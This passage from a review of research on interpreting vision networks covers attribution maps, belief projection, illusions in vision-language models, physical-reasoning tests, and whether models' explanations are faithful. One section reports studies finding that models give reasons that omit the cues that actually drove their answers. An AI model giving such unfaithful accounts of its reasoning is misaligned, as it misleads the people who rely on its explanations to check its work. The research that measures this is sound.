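Maps were most reliably useful for discovering that a network relies on something it shouldn't. People who saw maps were more likely to notice such a bias and better at predicting the mistakes it caused. In two studies by Adebayo and colleagues, participants with maps became less willing to recommend a biased network for sale, but didn't reject it completely.

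In three experiments that Julien Colin and others published in 2022, people tried to predict a network's answers, and whether attribution maps helped them depended on the problem. The maps helped when the network had a bias, and when people had to learn how it told two very similar kinds of leaf apart. They did not help when the network often confused two similar species of fox. The network presumably used much the same parts of the animal whether its answer was right or wrong, so the maps looked alike in both cases. Attribution maps show where the evidence is, but the network's answers about the foxes depended on how it interpreted that evidence.

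The same study also tested maps that highlighted whatever stood out in the picture, regardless of the network. People who saw these maps predicted the network worse than people who saw none. The real maps therefore helped because they gave information about the network, not just because they highlighted something.

Maps were much less useful when people had to classify the images themselves with the network's help. They gave no convincing benefit for everyday objects or similar breeds of dog, and they usually didn't improve the accuracy of doctors reading medical images or experts looking for mines in sonar images. The exception was that people who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better in a later test, probably because they learned from the maps where to look.

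The maps also influenced people when the network was wrong. In one medical study, they improved diagnosis when disease was present, but led doctors to find disease in healthy patients. In other studies, people agreed with the network more often without becoming more accurate. One found that a map highlighting a sensible part of the image made people accept the network's answer whether or not it was correct.

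Müller found that maps usually did worse than other kinds of explanation or more elaborate maps. In every study that combined a map with information about what the network had detected there, such as similar example images, the combination did better than the map alone. This is plausible, since the fox maps lacked that information. But researchers often ran these comparisons to promote a method they had just invented, which makes a favourable result more likely.

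### Belief projection

Sensible-looking maps can mislead because people already have expectations about how a network will behave. In a 2021 study by Scott Cheng-Hsin Yang and colleagues, people who had seen no explanation predicted that a network would classify images as they would themselves, which the researchers called belief projection. This is a reasonable strategy when the network is usually right, but it fails on the images where an explanation could be useful.

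Yang, Tomas Folke and Patrick Shafto turned the idea into a quantitative theory in 2022. It says that people start by expecting the network to answer as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the map they would have given to justify each possible answer. The closer the match, the more likely they think it is that the network gave that answer. In symbols,

P(answer | map) ∝ P(answer) · exp(−λ · d)

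Here P(answer) is how likely the person thought the answer was before seeing the map, and d is the distance between that map and the map the person would have given for that answer. The constant λ sets how much a mismatch counts, and ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The exponential comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to treat two things alike falls off exponentially as they become less similar.

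Suppose someone looks at a photograph of a cat on a sofa and thinks the network will answer "cat" with probability 0.9 and "sofa" with probability 0.1. The map highlights the sofa, so it is far from the person's own map for "cat" (d = 3) and close to their map for "sofa" (d = 0.5). With λ = 1, the two products are 0.9 × 0.050 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.607 = 0.061. After scaling these to sum to 1, the probability of "sofa" rises from 0.10 to 0.58.

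Whether the map has helped depends on what the network actually answered.

- If it answered "sofa", the map has corrected the person's prediction.
- If it answered "cat" because the cats in its training photographs often lay on sofas, a perfectly faithful map has led the person to the wrong prediction.
- If it had answered "fox" on the basis of the cat's face, the map would have highlighted the face, as the person expected, and they would have stayed with "cat".

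The last case resembles the experiment with the two foxes and shows why a well-placed map can make people accept a wrong answer. The theory can also explain much of the pattern in Müller's review. In tasks about the network, maps usually helped more when the network was wrong, because an unexpected map gives people a reason to stop assuming that the network will answer as a person would. When the network is right, that assumption already leads to the correct prediction, so an odd-looking map can only make predictions worse.

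Yang, Folke and Shafto tested the theory in an experiment with a preregistered analysis. People predicted an image classifier's answers from its attribution maps, and the theory matched their predictions quantitatively. This is good evidence about how people read maps, but not about whether the maps were faithful or useful. The formula describes people who misread a map just as well as people who read it correctly. It also describes a person's response to a single map. People who see many maps with the network's answers may learn to stop assuming that the network reasons as they do, and the experiment with leaves suggests that they sometimes can.

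The distance in the formula has to be the difference people perceive, which depends partly on how the map is drawn. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, asked people whether attribution maps fitted the object in a photograph. Their judgements changed depending on whether the map was a plain outline of the highlighted region, a set of contour lines or a coloured heatmap. People were also more willing to accept a map that covered too much of the object's surroundings than one that covered too little of the object. A distance that treats both errors alike would not capture this difference. Participants didn't have to predict a network's behaviour, but if the theory is right, a designer could change people's predictions just by drawing the same map so that it highlights a larger area.

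Belief projection also suggests that the best explanation depends on what people already know. In the 2021 study, maps helped people notice the network's mistakes on familiar categories, where they had a clear idea of what the map should look like. They had no such idea for unfamiliar categories, and example images were more helpful there for predicting when the network would be right.

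## Illusions, visual reasoning and explanations in words

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. A network trained to give correct answers gains nothing by making this mistake. If it makes the mistake anyway, that is better evidence of humanlike processing than a correct answer would be, because many different methods lead to the right length and fewer lead to the same wrong one. Tomer Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, compares illusions to error messages, which can tell a programmer more than a passed test. (This is not the Ullman who cropped photographs to measure the recognition gap.)

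When a network and people share an illusion, it only hints that they process images alike. In the "rotating snakes" picture, rings of coloured segments seem to turn although nothing moves. Eiji Watanabe and colleagues showed it to PredNet, a network trained to predict the next frame of a video. PredNet registered motion in the picture but none in a version that doesn't fool people. But Discover's *Optical Illusions Can Trick Artificial Intelligence, Just Like They Fool Us* reports that people see the snakes move only when their eyes move, and that the snakes freeze when people stare at one spot. PredNet has no eyes to move and couldn't freeze the snakes, so at least part of the cause must be different. People also differ in whether they see the motion. In one study, everyone in a group with an average age of about 23 saw it, compared with 16% of a group with an average age of 74.

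Ordinary image networks also share some illusions with people. In *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks Trained with Object Recognition*, Kobayashi and Nishida (2026) recovered illusory shapes from the early layers of networks trained to recognise objects, but not from untrained ones.

### A shift in position that networks don't make

After people watch something drift steadily in one direction, a stationary object looks slightly displaced in the opposite direction. This motion aftereffect is useful for experiments because the test picture is the same before and after, so any change must come from the observer. At York University in Canada, Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues used it to compare people, monkeys and artificial networks in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks* (2026).

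Twenty-two people watched stripes drift left or right, at first for 30 seconds and then for three seconds at a time. They then saw a picture of an object for 100 milliseconds and clicked where its centre had been. Their clicks shifted 0.20 degrees to the left after rightward motion and 0.13 degrees to the right after leftward motion. The gap of 0.33 degrees is small, about 4% of the picture's width, but was consistent across the 40 pictures.

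The researchers also recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. They trained a weighted sum of the neurons' responses to estimate an object's position, then applied the same sum to responses recorded after the monkeys had watched the stripes. The estimated position shifted 0.71 degrees to the left after rightward motion and 0.14 degrees to the right after leftward motion, though the second shift was not reliably different from zero. Rightward motion therefore accounted for most of the total gap of 0.84 degrees, and the claim that these neurons mirror human perception is better supported for rightward motion than for leftward motion.

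A standard image network has no memory, so it gives the same position for the same picture whatever came before and cannot show the aftereffect. The researchers therefore gave five such networks a form of fatigue, making their units' activity fade at rates measured in the monkeys' neurons. The gap was still under 0.002 degrees in every network. They also tried two video networks, which could respond to the stripes directly. The gap was 0.019 degrees for SlowFast and about zero for the other.

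Given the published spread across the 40 pictures, SlowFast's shift of 0.019 degrees is about five standard errors above zero, so it may be a real shift in the human direction, though only about a seventeenth of the size. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported in a conference abstract, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT*, that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the monkeys'. It is safer to conclude that the network's aftereffect is far smaller than the human one than to conclude that it has none.

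Finally, the researchers worked out how adaptation had changed the monkeys' neural responses and imposed the same change on the networks' features. The networks then showed the shift, which shows that their features can express it. But the imposed change came from neural data that already contained the shift, so the result doesn't explain what produces it.

These figures come from the March 2026 preprint. *Current Biology* has since published the study, according to Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026). Nautilus' *Human Vision Has Quirks That AI Can't Match* gives larger totals of 79 people, two macaques and nine networks. It also reports that nobody has tested the researchers' suggestions for building the aftereffect into networks, or shown that the aftereffect would improve their performance.

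### Seeing an illusion or remembering it

Vision-language models can also produce a human answer from their training text, which includes many descriptions of famous illusions. A model that recognises the Müller-Lyer figure can state the textbook answer without comparing the lines. Researchers test for this by altering the figure so that the textbook answer is wrong.

Ullman drew non-deceptive versions of ten illusions, such as arrows whose shafts really did differ greatly in length, or an ordinary duck. The three leading models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro) treated most of these as illusions. When the question began with "In the following visual illusion", they did so for all or nearly all of them. They also reported illusions in some of the plain control pictures.

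Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, did this on a larger scale with 27 illusions and 15 models from 2025 or earlier. They gradually changed each figure until the usual answer was wrong, and made matching pictures without the elements that cause the illusion. They asked each model whether the two targets were the same and, separately, whether they were different, and counted it as correct only if it got both questions right. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones. On the matching pictures, its score fell from 96.6% to 52.2%.

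The researchers divide the first fall by the second:

R = (91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2) = 1.97

They interpret an R well above 1 as memory overriding vision. Claude Opus 4.1 had an R of 1.01, which they describe as competition between memory and perception, and they attribute the Qwen models' values below 1 to weak vision. GPT-5's value suggests that recognising the illusion made its performance worse. But GPT-5 also missed about half the differences when there was no illusion to recognise, so its poor measurement explains much of its failure. The other interpretations are more speculative, since many combinations of memory and vision could produce an R of about 1.

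The researchers also tested models on size illusions, telling them to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. GPT-5's score rose by 64 percentage points on the altered figures but fell by 84 points on the originals. The researchers took the gain as a sign of hidden visual ability, but a model that had started to look carefully should have done well on both sets. A model would show this pattern if it had merely switched its usual answer from "same" to "different".

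*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on this problem. The method edits each picture to weaken or remove the misleading context before the model receives it. This may be sensible engineering, but it removes what made the picture a test of the model's perception.

### The newest illusion test

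In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) tested two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended thinking. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Some showed the usual figure, others reversed the elements that cause the illusion, for example by swapping the arrowheads and the fins, and control versions left those elements out.

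Each model answered eight kinds of question about every picture. One was about the physical fact ("Which line is actually longer?"). The other seven were about how the picture looked, and sometimes followed a warning, the name of the illusion, or a statement that the lines were equal. With repetitions, the models gave 460,800 answers.

When Watanabe asked for the physical fact, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. Haiku did so 3% of the time with thinking and 13% without. When he told the models the truth and then asked how the picture looked, they gave the illusory answer in 71% to 89% of cases. Similarly, the lines still look unequal to people who have measured them.

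The wording of such a question ("Even so, which line looks longer?") invites an answer other than "same", so Watanabe also calculated

D = answers naming the illusory side / all answers naming a side

over the normal and reversed pictures together. The illusory side is the top line in one picture and the bottom line in the other. A model that always says "top" therefore gets 0.5. Sonnet with thinking got 0.85 after being told the truth, and Haiku without thinking got 0.55. For Müller-Lyer figures, Sonnet named the illusory side every time it named one.

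This rules out a memorised answer, but a model could still have memorised the rule that the line with outward fins looks longer to people, and applied it wherever the fins are. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may only have learned how people describe such figures. The nearly perfect answers about physical length make this more likely. A person without a ruler who had never heard of the illusion would usually get that question wrong, whereas Sonnet seems to have been able to compare the lengths accurately all along. But a person who knows the illusion would also answer "same", so these answers aren't conclusive.

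A better test would combine the fins with small real differences in length. Psychologists measure the strength of an illusion by adjusting one line until the two look equal. If a model's answers about which line is physically longer switched from one line to the other at exact equality, the fins would not be affecting its measurement. If they switched when one line was 5% longer, the model would have something much more like the human illusion. Watanabe's pictures included real differences of 10%, but only in the controls, which had no fins. The models nearly always detected these differences, except for Haiku without thinking, which got 77%.

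Some of the models' answers clearly didn't depend on the illusion. In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs create the impression of a triangle. Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the triangle for people, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of cases. In at least 94% of cases, they also reported movement or shimmering in illusion-free versions of two "moving" patterns. The tendency to report absent illusions, which Ullman found in 2024, therefore persists in models from late 2026, at least for some figures.

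Both models come from one developer, and the study has no human participants. Watanabe took the expected illusions from the literature, so the drawings could be part of the reason the models didn't show some of them, such as the one that makes vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones.

### Physics, causes and preferences

Illusions test how a picture looks to a viewer, but people can also judge from a still picture whether a tower will fall, what would have happened without a collision, and what somebody wants. In 2017, Brenden Lake and colleagues argued that such abilities were basic to human thought and largely missing from neural networks. In *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested five vision-language models on these abilities with pictures from earlier psychology experiments and compared the models' answers with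 people's.

The first task was to judge from photographs whether towers of wooden blocks were stable. The 107 human participants were right only 66% of the time. GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than chance, although for Claude 3 the difference was not statistically significant. In a second task, based on the game Jenga, people and models had to say how many red blocks would fall if a grey one were removed. GPT-4V and a much smaller model, Fuyu, came fairly close to people. In a third task, they were shown the paths of two colliding balls and had to say whether one would have gone through a gate if the other had not been there.

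Two tasks required reasoning about other agents' minds. In one, an astronaut collected packages, crossing some kinds of terrain and avoiding others, and the observer had to infer which terrain was hard to cross and which packages the astronaut valued. In the other, a blue figure pushed or pulled boxes while a red figure tried to reach a star, and the observer had to say whether the blue figure was helping or hindering the red one.

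The table shows the share of the variation in people's answers (R²) that the most humanlike model accounted for, and the corresponding figure for people.

| Question | Closest model | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the tower stable? | GPT-4V | 0.066 | 0.354 |
| How responsible is one block for holding up the others? | GPT-4V | 0.027 | 0.268 |
| Would the ball have gone through without the collision? | Fuyu | 0.185 | 0.698 |
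| Is blue helping or hindering? | Otter | 0.038 | 0.858 |
| Would red have reached the star alone? | Claude 3 Opus | 0.032 | 0.688 |

Claude 3 Opus had the best figure for the astronaut, 0.110, on the value of the packages. Some models' answers hardly changed with the picture. When asked how responsible a block was for the tower's stability, Claude 3 Opus and Fuyu always answered 100, and two others always answered 50.

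These large gaps don't show that the models lacked an understanding of physics or motives. Several models could not reliably count one to three boxes, and a model that misperceives a scene will reason about the wrong scene. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues attribute part of the failure to weak basic vision. The format also left little room for reasoning. For some tasks, they limited GPT-4V's reply to a single word or number and Claude 3's to a few word fragments. Firestone's distinction between competence and performance applies here, since a person who had to answer immediately might also do worse.

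Matching people's judgments is also different from being right. People were wrong about a third of the towers, so a model that predicted every tower correctly would have matched those judgments rather poorly.

In *Testing the Limits of Fine-Tuning for Improving Visual Cognition*, Schulze Buschoff et al. (2025) trained vision-language models on correct answers to questions about physics and causes. The models improved on the tasks they were trained on, and in some cases came closer to human behaviour, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to pictures that looked different or to other kinds of task.

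These models, including GPT-4V from 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from 2024, are now old, and their scores are no guide to models of late 2026, which can reason at length before they answer. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) tested models that generate video. Each model had to show the solution to a problem in a video, such as moving a dot through a maze to fetch a key and then to the door of the same colour. The strongest model, from a group that included Veo 3.1 and Sora 2, performed far below humans. More training data helped up to a point but did not close the gap. Generating a correct video is harder than answering a question, so this result doesn't show how well a current vision-language model would judge a block tower.

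There is better evidence on how current vision-language models handle illusions than on how they judge physics or motives. Claude Sonnet 5.5 can compare lines and shades accurately but still misdescribe a familiar figure. To find out whether such models now judge towers, collisions and intentions as people do, researchers would need to repeat the older experiments with the same human data and let the models reason before answering.

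### Testing the reasons a model gives

If a vision-language model labels an animal a cat and its explanation is that the animal has pointed ears, the explanation is faithful only if the ears affected the label. Researchers can test this by changing the picture.

1. Ask the model what the picture shows and why, and record both the answer and the reason.
2. Change one thing. Either remove what the reason mentions, such as the ears, or add a cue that ought not to matter, such as a caption with the wrong answer.
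3. Ask again and compare both the answers and the reasons.

If the model still answers "cat" and still mentions the ears after they have gone, it didn't get that reason from the picture. If a false caption changes the answer to "dog" and the model then talks only about the shape of the muzzle, it has left out what made the difference. Researchers can summarise such omissions as

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue / all answers the cue changed

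Suppose the caption changes 40 answers out of 100, and the model's explanations refer to it in ten of those 40 cases. The rate is then 25%. The other 60 answers don't count, because the caption may not have influenced them.

A high rate of mentioning the caption is weaker evidence than a low one, because a model can mention a caption without having relied on it in the way it describes. If removing the ears doesn't change the model's answer, that doesn't prove its original reason was false, because it may have used the whiskers instead.

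Miles Turpin and colleagues made the method well known with text in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often and justified it with arguments about the content of the question, almost never mentioning the pattern. Sriram Balasubramanian and colleagues extended the method to images in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (2025). They found that models, even those trained to reason before answering, rarely mentioned subtle cues in the image that had influenced them, and mentioned explicit cues in the text more often. Sometimes a model reasoned its way to the correct answer and then abruptly gave a different one, so a reader could at least tell that something other than the stated reasoning had influenced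 the answer.

Models' explanations seem less likely to include visual cues than cues from text, which is worrying for anyone who wants to use these explanations to understand vision. One possible reason is that a cue in the text is already in words, while the model would first have to put a visual cue into words.

By contrast, Watanabe's experiment provides a small example of explanations that appear to be faithful. In a check before the main run, summaries of the models' thinking named the illusion and its typical answer before the models replied. This fits their behaviour, since they gave the typical answer even when Watanabe had removed what causes the illusion. The models appear to have recognised a famous figure, so an explanation that says this would be more faithful than one that describes a triangle.

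This evidence is still limited, because the summaries are not the full reasoning and the models gave much the same answers to these altered figures with thinking turned off. The written thoughts may therefore have described the cause correctly without being necessary for the answer.

### How well people explain themselves

People's explanations of their own judgements can fail the same kind of test as a model's explanations, even though they are the obvious standard for judging the model's.

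Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected much of the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. When asked why, the shoppers cited qualities such as the knit or the feel. Nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

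The last pair's position may have made it seem softer, in which case "it felt softer" is incomplete but not entirely wrong. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people don't observe the causes of their judgements but infer them from common beliefs about what usually causes such judgements, so an explanation will be correct when the belief behind it is correct. They reported that outsiders who had only heard a situation described tended to name the same causes as the people who had been in it.

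Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed in 2005 that people will explain choices they didn't make. Participants saw two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13% of these trials, and this failure to notice is called choice blindness. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons, some of which cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

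A participant who praises the earrings on the wrong face cannot be reporting what caused the choice. However, the faces were unfamiliar and nothing depended on the decision, so people may have forgotten which one they preferred. The experiment shows that a fluent, specific explanation can be false, but it does not measure how often people's explanations are false in everyday life.

Neither study concerned object recognition, but there is little reason to expect people to have better access to how they recognise objects. Recognition is very fast, and nobody experiences the steps that lead to it. Someone who says they recognised a cat by its ears may be relying on their knowledge of what cats look like, much as people project their own reasoning onto a network.

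Research on illusions depends on trusting people's reports of how things look, such as that the top line looks longer. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence doesn't undermine this trust, because it concerns people's reports of what caused a judgement, not of the judgement itself. With a vision-language model, even a report of how a picture looks is open to doubt, as the example of the triangle that wasn't there shows.

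### Human reasons as a standard

If both people and models can give false reasons, agreement between their reasons doesn't show that either set is faithful, and it is weak evidence that they recognise objects in the same way. Human explanations draw on shared beliefs about things like which features identify a cat, and language models have learned those beliefs from human writing. A model could therefore give a humanlike explanation whatever its image network relied on. Scoring explanations by their similarity to human ones measures plausibility, as does comparing attribution maps with human clicks.

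To measure faithfulness, researchers should compare each explanation with the behaviour of whoever gave it. Suppose a person and a model both say they recognise cats by their ears. When the experimenter covers the ears, the person's accuracy falls from 95% to 93% and the model's from 95% to 60%. These results support the model's explanation more than the person's. If researchers had only checked whether the model's explanation matched the person's, they would have given it a perfect score however much the model relied on ears, and would have missed the difference in how the two recognise cats.

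People also explain their own judgements unfaithfully, so it is unfair to treat this failing as peculiar to machines. But that does not excuse models from explaining themselves faithfully, because an unfaithful explanation is no more useful when people give them too. A doctor who has to decide whether a model relied on a tumour or on a mark left by the scanner needs to know what the model's answer depended on, even if no person could explain their own judgement that faithfully.
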